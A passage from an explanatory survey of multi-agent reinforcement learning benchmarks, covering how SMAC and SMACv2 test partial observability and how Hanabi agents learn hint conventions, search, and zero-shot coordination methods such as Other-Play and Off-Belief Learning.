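| corridor | 7.8 | 3.7 |
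| MMM2 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12 | 5.2 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 21 | 14 |

The error was below 10% on seven of the nine maps even with everything hidden. Ellis and colleagues took this as further evidence that the battles vary too little for agents to need their observations.

This test is weaker evidence than the open-loop one, because predicting a value is easier than choosing an action. A team's value falls as a battle goes on and fewer rewards remain, so a network can predict it fairly well from the time alone. The choice between two targets may depend on a much smaller difference. If attacking one zergling is worth 8.0 and another 8.3, an error of 8% is enough to hide which is better. On corridor, for example, the error was only 7.8%, but open-loop agents couldn't learn a good policy.

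### When hidden information matters

SMAC agents can't see the whole map, so researchers treat the battles as a Dec-POMDP. In a deterministic battle, this limit doesn't matter, because the starting position and the team's plan determine every later position, including those an agent can't see. Observations are useful only when something can vary between battles.

Even in a battle with chance events, some hidden information makes no difference to cooperation. It may be irrelevant to the task, or an agent may be able to work it out from what it sees. If no agent can discover it, the team can't use it either. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability *meaningful* when one agent sees something that

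- matters to what another agent should do now or later,
- is unknown to that other agent, and
- can't be inferred from what that other agent sees.

Each of the two robots with unreliable cameras has a reading that would help the other choose a shelf, but neither has any way to know the other's reading. This separation of information makes Dec-POMDPs very hard in theory, and no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP efficiently.

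SMAC has little meaningful partial observability because agents can see further than they can shoot and the two armies start fairly close together. By the time a marine is near enough to fire, it usually sees most of what its neighbours see. A team can do well if its members walk into range and attack the enemies in front of them, so they rarely need information that only a teammate has.

### Random battles in SMACv2

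SMACv2 addresses the lack of variety by creating a new battle for each episode. It has 15 scenarios, five for each of StarCraft's three races: 5 units against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11, and 20 against 23.

The program picks each unit at random from three types. A Terran unit, for example, has a 45% chance of being a marine, a 45% chance of being a marauder (a tougher infantry unit) and a 10% chance of being a medivac. This allows 21 different teams of five. Medivacs are rare because they can't attack. Banelings, which roll into enemies and explode, are rare because when there were many of them, agents learned to spread out and hide in the corners so that the enemy's banelings might blow themselves up. If the armies are the same size, they contain the same types of unit. If the enemy army is larger, the program draws its extra units in the same way.

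Starting positions are also random. In some battles, the allies appear at random on one side of the map and the enemies take mirror-image positions on the other. In others, the allies start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. Units have the same sight and attack ranges as in StarCraft II, except that every unit can attack from at least two squares away. SMAC gave zealots and stalkers the same nominal attack range, although a zealot has to get close to do damage.

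Ellis and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each scenario, for 10 million steps. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any scenario. Agents that could see the battle had roughly even win rates when the sides were equal but very low ones when outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23. Battles with Zerg units were the hardest, and adding more agents to both sides barely changed the difficulty. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, although the final results were close on most maps and MAPPO was still improving on some when training ended. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so seeing the whole battle during training still gave little benefit.

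To find out where the difficulty came from, Ellis and colleagues removed the changes one at a time in the five-unit battles. With fixed starting positions, MAPPO won nearly every battle. Teams of a single unit type were also easier to train, while the new sight and attack ranges had only a small effect. Agents without memory did clearly worse but still learned reasonable policies. Most of the challenge therefore comes from handling many different battles, and relatively little from working out what teammates know.

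In the masking test, hiding everything raised the error by 12 to 18 percentage points in SMACv2's five-unit battles, compared with at most 7 on the original maps. Enemy health was the most informative single feature.

### Giving one agent the only view of an enemy

Random battles don't by themselves create meaningful partial observability, so Ellis and colleagues added a variant, the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally from then on. Every other agent gets a random draw that succeeds with probability $p$, and if the draw fails, the agent can't see that enemy even at close range. If the agent that first spotted the enemy dies, the next one to come within range can see it, and the others get a new draw.

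The recommended setting is $p = 0$, so only one agent at a time can see each enemy. The agents have no communication channel, so they can share what they know only through their behaviour, for example if one marine's movements lead the others towards a target.

This variant also removes the list of legal actions, and an impossible attack does nothing. When Ellis and colleagues kept the list, the results for $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ were very similar. Six agents fight five enemies because in even battles the agents were still struggling with more basic skills.

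With $p = 1$, where every agent could see every enemy in range, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some battles. With $p = 0$, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and they did not do much better with $p = 0.5$. Ellis and colleagues see the gap as room for algorithms that learn to communicate through actions. But they didn't establish how well the best possible team could do at $p = 0$. Some of the gap may be impossible to close, because five of the six agents can't see a given enemy and have no direct way to learn where it is.

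### Doubts about SMACv2

Several recent studies question whether SMACv2 tests what its designers intended. In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the agents' sight range from nine squares to three, and MAPPO's win rate fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe the test as using SMACv2, but the figure caption refers to the original SMAC tasks. They concluded that the agents' observations still contained enough information.

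The result may have other explanations. The list of legal actions could have helped, since an agent can use it to tell when an unseen enemy is within shooting range. MAPPO may also make poor use of information from further away. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave each agent the whole team's observations, and this made MAPPO worse on some maps. A small drop in the win rate therefore shows that MAPPO gained little from seeing further, but a better algorithm might have gained more.

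Yang and colleagues made the task harder by hiding the enemies' types and health. Their method, which trains a generative model to reconstruct the full battle from the agents' observations, beat the alternatives on most of the modified maps. This supports their view that missing information matters more when agents can't see which enemies are weak.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, raise the related worry that agents may succeed by learning conventions that need neither observation nor memory. Their clearest example is a toy game, not StarCraft. Four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose, and the team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. Agents that could see their neighbours' previous actions scored between 9.6 and 10.0. Agents that received no observations still scored about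 9, because they had settled on fixed patterns of actions. When partners with different habits replaced two of the four, every team's score fell to between 4 and 5. Agents with memory that trained with such partners from the start learned to watch them and remember their habits.

On SMACv2 battles, Tessera and colleagues found a more mixed picture. Agents with memory did much better than agents without it, so these battles do reward remembering. To measure how far the agents relied on what they saw, they estimated the *mutual information* between observations and actions:

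$$I(O;A) = \sum_{o,a} p(o,a)\,\log\frac{p(o,a)}{p(o)\,p(a)}$$

This measure is zero if knowing the observation doesn't help predict the action. With ten possible actions, its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.3. In SMACv2, it reached about 22% of that maximum, and the corresponding figure for memory was 33%. In Hanabi, the figures were 69% and 32%. Tessera and colleagues concluded that SMACv2 is a real improvement on SMAC but could require more of its agents.

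The 22% figure looks worse than it is because agents can reach the maximum only if they use all ten actions equally often, which a good fighter has no reason to do. Suppose an agent takes one action 80% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Even if its observations completely determined its actions, the mutual information would be only about 0.94, or 41% of the maximum. The comparison with Hanabi is also uncertain, because players in the two games may spread their choices differently.

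There are also doubts about whether SMACv2 punishes failures of coordination. In *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) developed a method that models how agents influence one another. They tested it on Gather, a game in which five agents must meet at one of three places and only some of them know which is best. The team receives a reward of 10 if everyone reaches the best place, 5 if everyone meets at another, and -5 if only some agents reach the best place. The method succeeded about 98% of the time, while QMIX and VDN failed to learn any useful coordination.

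In a SMACv2 battle between teams of five Protoss units, however, QMIX beat the new method. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because SMACv2 lacks strong traps such as relative overgeneralisation. They didn't test that explanation, and they used only one SMACv2 scenario. StarCraft researchers have also spent years tuning QMIX, which may have given it an advantage. Still, an algorithm that can't learn Gather can do well in SMACv2, so a high score there is weak evidence that a team can handle such traps.

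### Choosing maps and reporting scores

Gorsane and colleagues had already shown, by comparing QMIX and VDN on six maps, how much the choice of maps matters. The open-loop test also suggests that a paper reporting only 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z could show excellent teamwork on maps where agents hardly need their observations. Even the experiments of Lee and colleagues on missing allies used 2s3z and 1c3s5z among their six main maps.

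Gorsane and colleagues also found that papers at leading conferences most often used a single benchmark and relied on its different scenarios for variety. Ellis and colleagues warn against this and recommend using several benchmarks where possible. All the original SMAC maps had fixed starting positions, so testing on more of them couldn't reveal what happened when the positions changed.

Yu and colleagues compared QMIX and MAPPO on both SMAC and a simulated football game. On 18 of the 23 SMAC maps they tested, QMIX came within ten percentage points of MAPPO. In six football scenarios, QMIX succeeded at most 16% of the time and MAPPO at least 65%. The SMAC results alone would have made the two algorithms seem much closer.

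A single win rate can also hide large differences between training runs. MAPPO's median win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z was 84%, but the standard deviation across six runs was 34 percentage points, so at least one run must have gone badly. The length of training matters too. On MMM2, one version of MAPPO had a median of 28% when Yu and colleagues stopped training early to match another algorithm's training time, and 88% when they let it continue.

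Scores on SMACv2 are particularly hard to compare across papers. Yang and colleagues hid some of the enemies' features, Gupta and colleagues used a single scenario, and Tessera and colleagues used a reimplementation that doesn't run StarCraft II. An algorithm with a higher win rate in one of these papers isn't necessarily better than an algorithm in another.

### What SMAC still tests

A map that agents can win without using their observations may still be hard to learn. The agents have to find a winning sequence of actions, and the number of joint actions makes this difficult even when every battle is the same. SMAC therefore remains a useful test of exploration. QMIX's agents start by acting at random and gradually do so less often. When Hu and colleagues extended this period from 100,000 steps to 500,000, the win rate rose by 38 percentage points on 6h_vs_8z and by 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z,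 but training collapsed when they extended it to a million.

SMAC also tests credit assignment. In 27m_vs_30m, 27 agents must each learn their own part from one shared reward, a problem that does not depend on how much they can see. This map separated the algorithms more clearly than most in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, but with enough tuning both QMIX and VDN reached a 100% win rate. Final win rates on the original maps now do little to distinguish good methods, so the amount of training a method needs to reach a high win rate is often more informative.

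## How Hanabi tests communication through limited hints

Unlike SMAC units, Hanabi players constantly need information that only their teammates have. They hold their cards facing outward, so each player can see every hand except their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players, and four cards in games with four or five.

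On each turn, a player must do one of the following:

- Give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. The player chooses a teammate and a colour or number, then points out every card in that teammate's hand that matches. "Your first and third cards are red" is a legal hint. At least one card has to match.
- Discard a card and draw a new one. This gets a token back, though the team can never have more than eight.
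- Play a card and draw a new one. If the card is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack, and a 5 also earns a token. If it isn't, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. It also ends after someone draws the last card and every player has had one more turn. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

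Careless discards can also lower the maximum score. If the players discard both green 2s, the green stack can never get past 1, and the team loses four possible points. Some shuffles make a score of 25 impossible however well the team plays, and Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) note in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* that nobody knows the highest possible average score.

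### Why literal hints are not enough

Bard and colleagues calculated that two players can give at most 29 hints in a game where they play all 25 cards they need. The team starts with eight hint tokens and can earn four more by completing stacks, since the fifth completed stack ends the game. It can also earn tokens by discarding the other 25 cards, but it has time to discard at most 17 of them. When the deck runs out, the players hold ten cards between them and have one turn each, so they can play at most two of the ten and are left holding eight. The total is therefore 8 + 4 + 17 = 29. By the same reasoning, the limit is 25 hints for three or four players and 22 for five, because larger teams are left holding more cards at the end.

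A player needs to know both a card's colour and its number to identify it completely, so identifying 25 cards takes 50 facts. With 29 hints, each hint would have to supply about 1.7 new facts about cards the team needs, and with 22 hints, about 2.3. One hint can cover several cards, and players can sometimes work out a card by elimination, but the useful cards in a hand rarely share a colour or number. Players also need hints about cards they mustn't discard.

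Players can often play a card without knowing both its colour and its number. At the start of the game, a player who knows that a card is a 1 can play it whatever its colour. Later, the choice of hint can also convey information. Suppose Ben holds a red 1, which the team can play, and a yellow 1, which it can't. A hint about 1s would point to both cards, so his teammate Ana says "red", which points only to the playable one. Ben doesn't know that the card is a 1, but he can guess that Ana wants him to play it, since she would have little other reason to mention it.

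### A finesse

Experienced players take this further with a move called a *finesse*. This example follows one by Bard and colleagues. Ana, Ben and Cleo take turns in that order. The red and blue stacks are empty, the white stack has its 1, and the yellow stack has reached 2. Both green 2s are in the discard pile, so the only 2 anyone can play now is the white one. Cleo holds the red 2, and Ben's newest card is the red 1, although he doesn't know it.

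1. Ana tells Cleo that she has a 2. Cleo is likely to assume that it is the white 2 and plan to play it.
2. Ben sees that Cleo's card is actually the red 2, and that playing it now would cost a life. Ana can see this as well, so Ben wonders why she gave the hint.
3. The hint makes sense if someone plays the red 1 before Cleo's turn. Only Ben plays before Cleo, so he must have it.
4. Players usually expect the missing card to be the newest one, so Ben plays his newest card. It is the red 1.
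5. Cleo plays her 2, which now fits on the red stack.

The team has played two cards with one hint token, and Ana gave no hint about Ben's hand. But the move depends on Ben trusting her. If he thinks Ana has made a mistake and does something else, Cleo may lose a life. If Ana has made a mistake and he trusts her, he plays a card he knows nothing about.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses a three-player Hanabi example to study this kind of reasoning in formal logic. A player can infer what she holds from a hint given to another player if she knows the hint-giver's strategy.

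### A code based on hat puzzles

A team that agrees on its strategy beforehand can get much more information from each hint. In a hat puzzle, people have to work out the colour of their own hat from the hats they see on others. Hanabi has the same structure, since players see each other's cards but not their own. In 2015, Cox and colleagues published a five-player strategy based on this similarity, and a program called HatBot uses it.

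Each listener holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, which makes eight possible actions. Suppose the numbers 0 to 3 mean playing the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 mean discarding those same cards. A fixed set of rules determines the best action for any hand. Everyone except the owner can see the hand, so they can all work out that action.

Ana looks at her four teammates' hands and finds that the rules recommend actions 3, 6, 1 and 7. She adds these to get 17 and takes the remainder after dividing by 8 (the sum *modulo* 8), which is 1. She can give eight kinds of hint, because she can tell any of four teammates about either a colour or a number. The team has agreed on a number for each kind, so she gives the hint that stands for 1.

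Cleo's recommended action is 6, but she can't see her own hand. She can see the hands that lead to 3, 1 and 7, which add up to 11. She subtracts this from Ana's number and gets −10, which is equal to 6 modulo 8. She therefore discards her third card. The other listeners do the same calculation:

| Listener | Sum of the other three actions | 1 minus that sum | Result modulo 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 14 | −13 | 3 |
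| Cleo | 11 | −10 | 6 |
| Dev | 16 | −15 | 1 |
| Eva | 10 | −9 | 7 |

One hint has given each of four players an instruction. This works because each listener already knows three of the four numbers, and each is missing a different one. Ana may have told Ben that he has a blue card, but the players ignore that literal meaning and use only the number the hint stands for.

WTFWThat, a later program, uses a similar code to tell players about their cards instead of recommending actions. It can play with two to five players, but the code is much less useful with two because each hint can inform only one player instead of several.

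### The 2019 results

Bard and colleagues proposed two regimes for self-play training. The *sample-limited* regime tests how efficiently an agent learns by limiting it to 100 million turns of experience. The *unlimited* regime tests how well a method eventually plays, with no limit on experience or computing time. For both regimes, they recommended testing the best training run on at least 1,000 games. Reporting the best run makes a method look better than reporting the median run, which is the usual practice for SMAC.

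Bard and colleagues tested three learning agents, including Rainbow and the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA). Rainbow, which learns the value of each action, trained for 100 million turns, or about a week on one graphics card. ACHA adjusts its policy directly and has a memory of earlier turns. It trained for 20 billion turns, which they estimated took up to 100 years of processor time.

The third, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), tracks everything the players jointly know about the cards. Whenever a player acts, BAD updates the probabilities of the possible hands based on which ones would have led that player's policy to choose the action. Random exploration would make actions less informative, so BAD explores by trying different deterministic policies, under which a given hand always leads to the same action.

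The table shows average scores, with lost games counted as zero. The first four programs follow rules written by people. SmartBot tracks what everyone knows, and FireFlower uses conventions similar to those of human players.

| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | – |
| HatBot | – | – | – | 22.56 |
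| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |

With five players, ACHA averaged 16.80, while WTFWThat averaged 24.89 and got a perfect score in 91.5% of its games. A learning agent came first only in the two-player game, where BAD averaged 23.92 and got a perfect score in 58.6% of games. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) gives a slightly higher average for BAD, 24.17 after 16.3 billion turns.

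Programs can rank differently by average score and by share of perfect games. FireFlower, whose author designed it to maximise the chance of a perfect game, had a lower average than SmartBot with two players but achieved a perfect score in 52.6% of its games, compared with 29.6% for SmartBot.

Conventions are hard to learn because they help only if both sides follow them. Suppose Ana starts using blue hints to mean "discard your fourth card". This doesn't help until Ben interprets them that way, and he has no reason to until Ana uses them consistently. In the worst case, players neither give meaningful hints nor pay attention to them, and no player can improve the result alone. When Bard and colleagues ran ACHA many times with the same settings in the two-player game, about a third of the runs got stuck below 15 points.

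Successful runs also settled on different conventions. One ACHA agent used colour hints to show that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, and another used them to show which card to play. As with the ten levers, agents from separate runs therefore played very badly together.

### Later scores and the role of search

Much of the later progress came from having agents search before each move. Lerer and colleagues developed SPARTA, which starts with a *blueprint*, a complete policy that all the players know. In the simplest version, one player searches for better moves while the others follow the blueprint.

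The searching player first works out which hands it could be holding. Suppose the blueprint always gives a hint when a partner has a playable 1 and tokens are available. If the searcher's partner discards while tokens are available, the searcher can rule out every hand that contains a playable 1. According to Facebook AI (2019), where the researchers worked, getting the probability of each possible hand right is the hardest part of search in Hanabi.

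The searcher then considers each legal action (at most 20 in a two-player game). For each one, it samples possible hands and simulates the rest of the game many times, with everyone following the blueprint after that action. It chooses the action with the highest average score if the gain over the blueprint's action is more than 0.05 points, and otherwise follows the blueprint.

Lerer and colleagues proved that search can't make the expected score much worse, as long as it uses enough simulations. If $V_s$ is the expected score with search and $V_b$ is the score with the blueprint alone, then

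$$V_s - V_b \geq -\frac{2T\Delta|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of turns, $\Delta$ is the range of possible rewards, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $N$ is the number of simulations per move. This guarantee is very weak in practice. With 60 turns, a range of 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, it says only that search will cost no more than 600 points, in a game with a maximum score of 25. The better evidence is that search improved every blueprint they tested.

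Letting both players search is harder. If Ana departs from the blueprint and Ben doesn't realise it, he will draw the wrong conclusions from her moves. When Lerer and colleagues had two SmartBots search independently and act on any apparent improvement, their average score fell from 22.99 to about 14. SPARTA avoids this by making Ben repeat Ana's search, using the same random numbers, for every hand she might have. There can be almost 10 million such hands, so the players wait until later moves have ruled most of them out. If too many remain, they follow the blueprint.

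Lerer and colleagues applied SPARTA to SAD, a simplified version of BAD. In the two-player game, SAD averaged 24.08 points without search, 24.53 with one player searching and 24.61 with both. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1% without search to 75.5% with both players searching. There are no reliable figures for human players, but experienced players told the researchers that top pairs might get a perfect score 60% to 70% of the time when aiming for one.

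Search also improved the hat code. The table shows average scores with and without one searching player, where "hat code" means WTFWThat.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| SAD with search | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
| Hat code | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Hat code with search | 22.78 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

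*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) still listed the hat code with search as the best method for three to five players. For two players, it listed a newer method from *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which averaged 24.62 points.

SPARTA evaluates one move at a time and assumes that everyone will then return to the blueprint. It therefore misses plans in which Ana's unusual move helps only if Ben follows it with an unusual move of his own. Checking all such plans would require comparing about $20^{20}$ combinations. Fickinger and colleagues instead briefly trained the blueprint's neural network further before a move, using positions that fit what all the players knew. The new policy could change what both players did next. Each move took about three minutes.

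*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) introduced a much faster method. Its search matched the score of 24.62 in about two seconds per move. It estimates the value $q(a)$ of each action and then adjusts the blueprint's probabilities $\pi(a)$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}$$

The agent plays the action with the highest new probability. The step size $\eta$ controls how easily it gives up its usual choice. For example, if the blueprint chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and $\eta$ is 2, the agent still plays A when B is worth half a point more, because B's relative weight rises from 0.1 to only 0.27, compared with 0.9 for A. If B is worth two points more, its weight rises to about 5.5 and the agent switches. Small apparent gains therefore don't lead agents to abandon habits that their partners rely on.

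Agents can now do almost as well without searching. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) reports tests of two-player agents from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025). The agents trained with IPPO, the independent learner that did surprisingly well in SMAC, averaged 24.53.

The top scores are now too close to rank methods reliably. Fickinger and colleagues measured 24.61 for SPARTA and 24.62 for their own method over 2,000 games each, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03. The gap was clearer in a harder version with only two hint tokens, where their method scored perfectly in 31% of games and SPARTA in 27%.

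### Scoring a lost game

Bard and colleagues follow the published rules and give a team zero if it loses all three lives. Much of the earlier research let the team keep a point for every card it had successfully played. The scoring rule can change which program ranks higher.

Suppose one team scores 24 in 80% of its games but loses its last life with 20 cards on the stacks in the other 20%. A more cautious team always scores 21. If teams keep the points they had when they lost, the first team has the higher average, at 23.2. If lost games count as zero, its average drops to 19.2, below the cautious team's 21.

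Some published Hanabi scores are hard to compare because they treat lost games differently. The winner of a 2018 competition averaged 20.57 across games with two to five players, and ACHA's four scores in the 2019 table average 20.34. ACHA may still have been the stronger player, because the competition let teams keep their points from lost games and Bard and colleagues didn't. Work on language models has the same problem. Chirra and colleagues compared a score of 21.93 for programs written by AI coding agents with an earlier language-model result of 17.5. The earlier result included points from lost games, so the real difference may be larger.

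Bard and colleagues expect the rule that a lost game scores zero to matter less in self-play, where partners seldom misread each other, than in games between unfamiliar partners. The rule can still affect training, because an agent that gets nothing for a lost game may become too cautious to play uncertain cards. Lerer and colleagues therefore let one of their agents keep its points from lost games during training and applied the rule only in tests.

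### Does Hanabi test theory of mind?

*Theory of mind* is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, intentions and other mental states to them. Bard and colleagues argue that Hanabi makes this reasoning central. They note that beginners start hinting at playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards they know only partly, because they assume that a hint has a purpose. Guides for advanced players also explain conventions in terms of what each player will think.

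That is reasonable evidence about how people play Hanabi, but the hat code shows that a program can score highly without playing the same way. Cleo has to know which cards the others can see, but she doesn't need to know what Ana believes or wants. She adds three numbers and subtracts the total. With four players, one of them searching, this approach averages 24.96 points and gets a perfect score in 96.4% of games.

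The rules allow the hat code, though Lerer and colleagues remark that people consider it "somewhat against the spirit of the game" because it ignores what hints literally mean. You can't tell from a self-play score whether agents used the code or the reasoning behind a finesse. The code does poorly with two players, so a high score in that version must come from something else. But IPPO averages 24.53 with two players without any component designed to represent a partner's beliefs. Its network might have learned to represent them anyway, but the score doesn't show whether it did. In *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers on theory of mind in AI, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) list how to measure it in current systems as one of the field's core questions.

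BAD and SPARTA come closer to theory of mind, since both infer hidden cards from a partner's choices. Bard and colleagues found it suggestive that BAD did so much better than the other learning agents in two-player games. However, both methods require knowing exactly how the partner chooses its actions, which people usually do not know when they reason about others.

Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) tested the idea more directly in *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*. They gave Rainbow agents estimates of their own hand and of what each partner believed about that partner's own hand. The two estimates are connected because Ben can see Ana's cards and so knows he doesn't have those copies. To estimate Ben's beliefs, Ana has to guess her own hand and then consider what Ben would conclude from seeing it.

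Within the limit of 100 million turns, these estimates alone didn't raise scores above those of ordinary Rainbow agents. Fuchs and colleagues then added a reward for hints that brought a partner's estimated beliefs closer to the partner's real hand. With this reward, the agents did better than Rainbow, by about two points in the five-player game. Modelling a partner's beliefs therefore helped decide which hints to reward, but much of the gain may have come from agents being rewarded directly for sharing information.

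Even a finesse doesn't prove that a player is reasoning about someone else's mind. Chirra and colleagues gave AI coding agents a written description of human conventions, and the resulting programs could perform finesses. A program can follow a rule such as "if the next player is about to make a mistake after a hint, play your newest card" without working out why it makes sense.

Fixed rules are harder to rely on when the partner may not share them. For this reason, *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) rules out hat codes for games with people or a mixture of programs. Bard and colleagues accordingly made play with unfamiliar partners their second challenge. They recommended letting an agent watch ten games between its future teammates before joining them, to give it a chance to learn what their hints mean.

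## Playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

"The Hanabi Challenge", the paper that proposed the game as a benchmark, also tested learning agents with unfamiliar partners. Ten ACHA agents from separate training runs and the best Rainbow agent played 1,000 two-player games in every pairing. The agents averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply with other partners, and some scored close to zero with every other agent. Four-player games, in which one agent joined three copies of another, gave similar results.

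Hand-written programs were just as hard to pair with unfamiliar partners. When the researchers paired ACHA with SmartBot, SmartBot crashed in every game because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's code assumes nobody will make. Simple fixes only produced scores of zero.

The table includes only one Rainbow agent because those from separate runs had learned nearly identical strategies. They mostly gave number hints, usually to show that the partner's newest card was playable. The researchers suspected that this was partly because Rainbow remembers only the last action, which leaves it fewer conventions to choose from. Two Rainbow agents from different runs would presumably have played well together, but Rainbow still played poorly with ACHA agents. Playing well with agents from other runs of the same training program therefore doesn't show that an agent can play with other partners.

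### Two equally good conventions

*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with an independently developed partner without practising together first. The developers may agree in advance on a general way of training agents, but not on how to play a particular game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* using Cat and Dog, a small game from earlier work on Hanabi.

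Ana sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability. Ben is behind a wall and can't see it. Ana can turn on a light on Ben's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses the team 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1 point. If the game continues, Ben either guesses the animal or passes. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and passing earns 0.5.

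The light can carry all the information Ben needs, but there are two ways to use it. The table shows the team's score if Ben trusts the light.

| Ana's policy | Ben reads "on" as cat | Ben reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| "On" means cat | 10 | −10 |
| "On" means dog | −10 | 10 |
| Remove the wall | 5 | 5 |

Let $\pi$ be the joint policy in which "on" means cat, and $\rho$ the one in which it means dog. Both have a self-play score of 10. Their cross-play score, using the definition given earlier, is

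$$XP(\pi,\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-10 - 10\right] = -10$$

If each training run is equally likely to settle on either convention, two separately trained agents agree half the time and score 0 on average. Removing the wall scores −5 + 10 = 5 with any partner who guesses what he sees, so it does better than a convention with an unfamiliar partner, though worse in self-play.

The light is worth using only if Ana has good reason to expect that Ben shares her convention. If the probability that he does is $q$, signalling earns $10q - 10(1-q)$ on average, which exceeds 5 only when $q$ is above 75%.

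### Other-Play

Self-play training never gives an agent a reason to learn to work with partners who use other conventions, because its training partner always shares its own. Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed a method called Other-Play to address this in their 2020 paper on the ten-lever game.

1. The designer lists the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of swapping labels that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so they can be rearranged in 5! = 120 ways.
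2. In each training game, the program picks one of these rearrangements at random and applies it to one player. Everything blue might look green to Ben, including the cards, the stacks and Ana's hints.
3. The agents learn to maximise their average score over all the rearrangements:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the random rearrangement, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after the labels have been swapped.

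If Ana uses blue hints to mean "discard your fourth card", Ben can't learn to respond, because he may receive the hint as green or red. Agents can still learn a rule such as "play the newest card that a colour hint points to", because it works for any colour. In Cat and Dog, swapping the animals' names turns one signalling convention into the other. Signalling therefore earns an average reward of 0 in training, and the agents learn to remove the wall instead.

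Other-Play's main weakness is that somebody has to identify the game's symmetries first. Chirra and colleagues note that this limits the method in games where the symmetries are unknown or hard to find. Other-Play also only addresses conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. Hanabi's numbers aren't interchangeable, since the deck has three 1s of each colour and only one 5. Agents from two training runs could therefore still interpret a hint about 4s differently.

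In Yokai, the cooperative card game mentioned earlier, Other-Play narrowed the gap between agents' scores with themselves and with agents from other runs, but did not close it. With nine cards and perfect memory, ordinary IPPO agents averaged 7.5 with themselves and 1.6 with agents from other runs. Other-Play agents averaged 6.6 with themselves and 4.8 with one another across runs.

### Off-Belief Learning

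Private conventions also depend on how the receiver interprets an action. Off-Belief Learning (OBL, 2021) controls this interpretation directly by training agents to interpret past actions as if they came from a fixed policy, whatever policy the partner actually followed.

At the first level, that fixed policy $\pi_0$ acts at random. After seeing an action, the agent updates its beliefs about the hidden cards as if $\pi_0$ had chosen it:

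$$P(\text{cards} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{cards})\,\pi_0(\text{action} \mid \text{cards})$$

A random player is just as likely to turn on the light for a cat as for a dog, so Ben learns nothing from the light. Guessing would average 0, so he passes and earns 0.5. Ana's signals are now worth only 0.5, compared with 1 for ending the game and 5 for removing the wall, so she removes the wall, and neither player needs to know that the game has a symmetry.

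In Hanabi, a first-level agent learns little more from a hint than its literal content. But it doesn't assume that its partner will continue to act at random. The training program samples hidden cards that fit the agent's beliefs and simulates the rest of the game with both players following the new policy. So Ana can learn that it helps to tell Ben which cards are 1s, because he'll use the information.

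Training then repeats the process with the new policy in place of $\pi_0$. If first-level players tend to hint at cards their partners can use, a second-level Ben can infer that a card Ana points out is probably useful. Every run builds its conventions from the same starting point, so separate runs should arrive at similar ones.

Chirra and colleagues tested trained agents from earlier papers in two-player Hanabi. Ordinary IPPO agents had excellent self-play scores but averaged only 15.63 with agents from other runs. OBL agents scored almost as well across runs as they did with themselves. Fourth-level OBL agents averaged 24.12 with themselves and 23.76 across runs, and sixth-level OBL agents trained with IPPO averaged 24.35 and 24.32.

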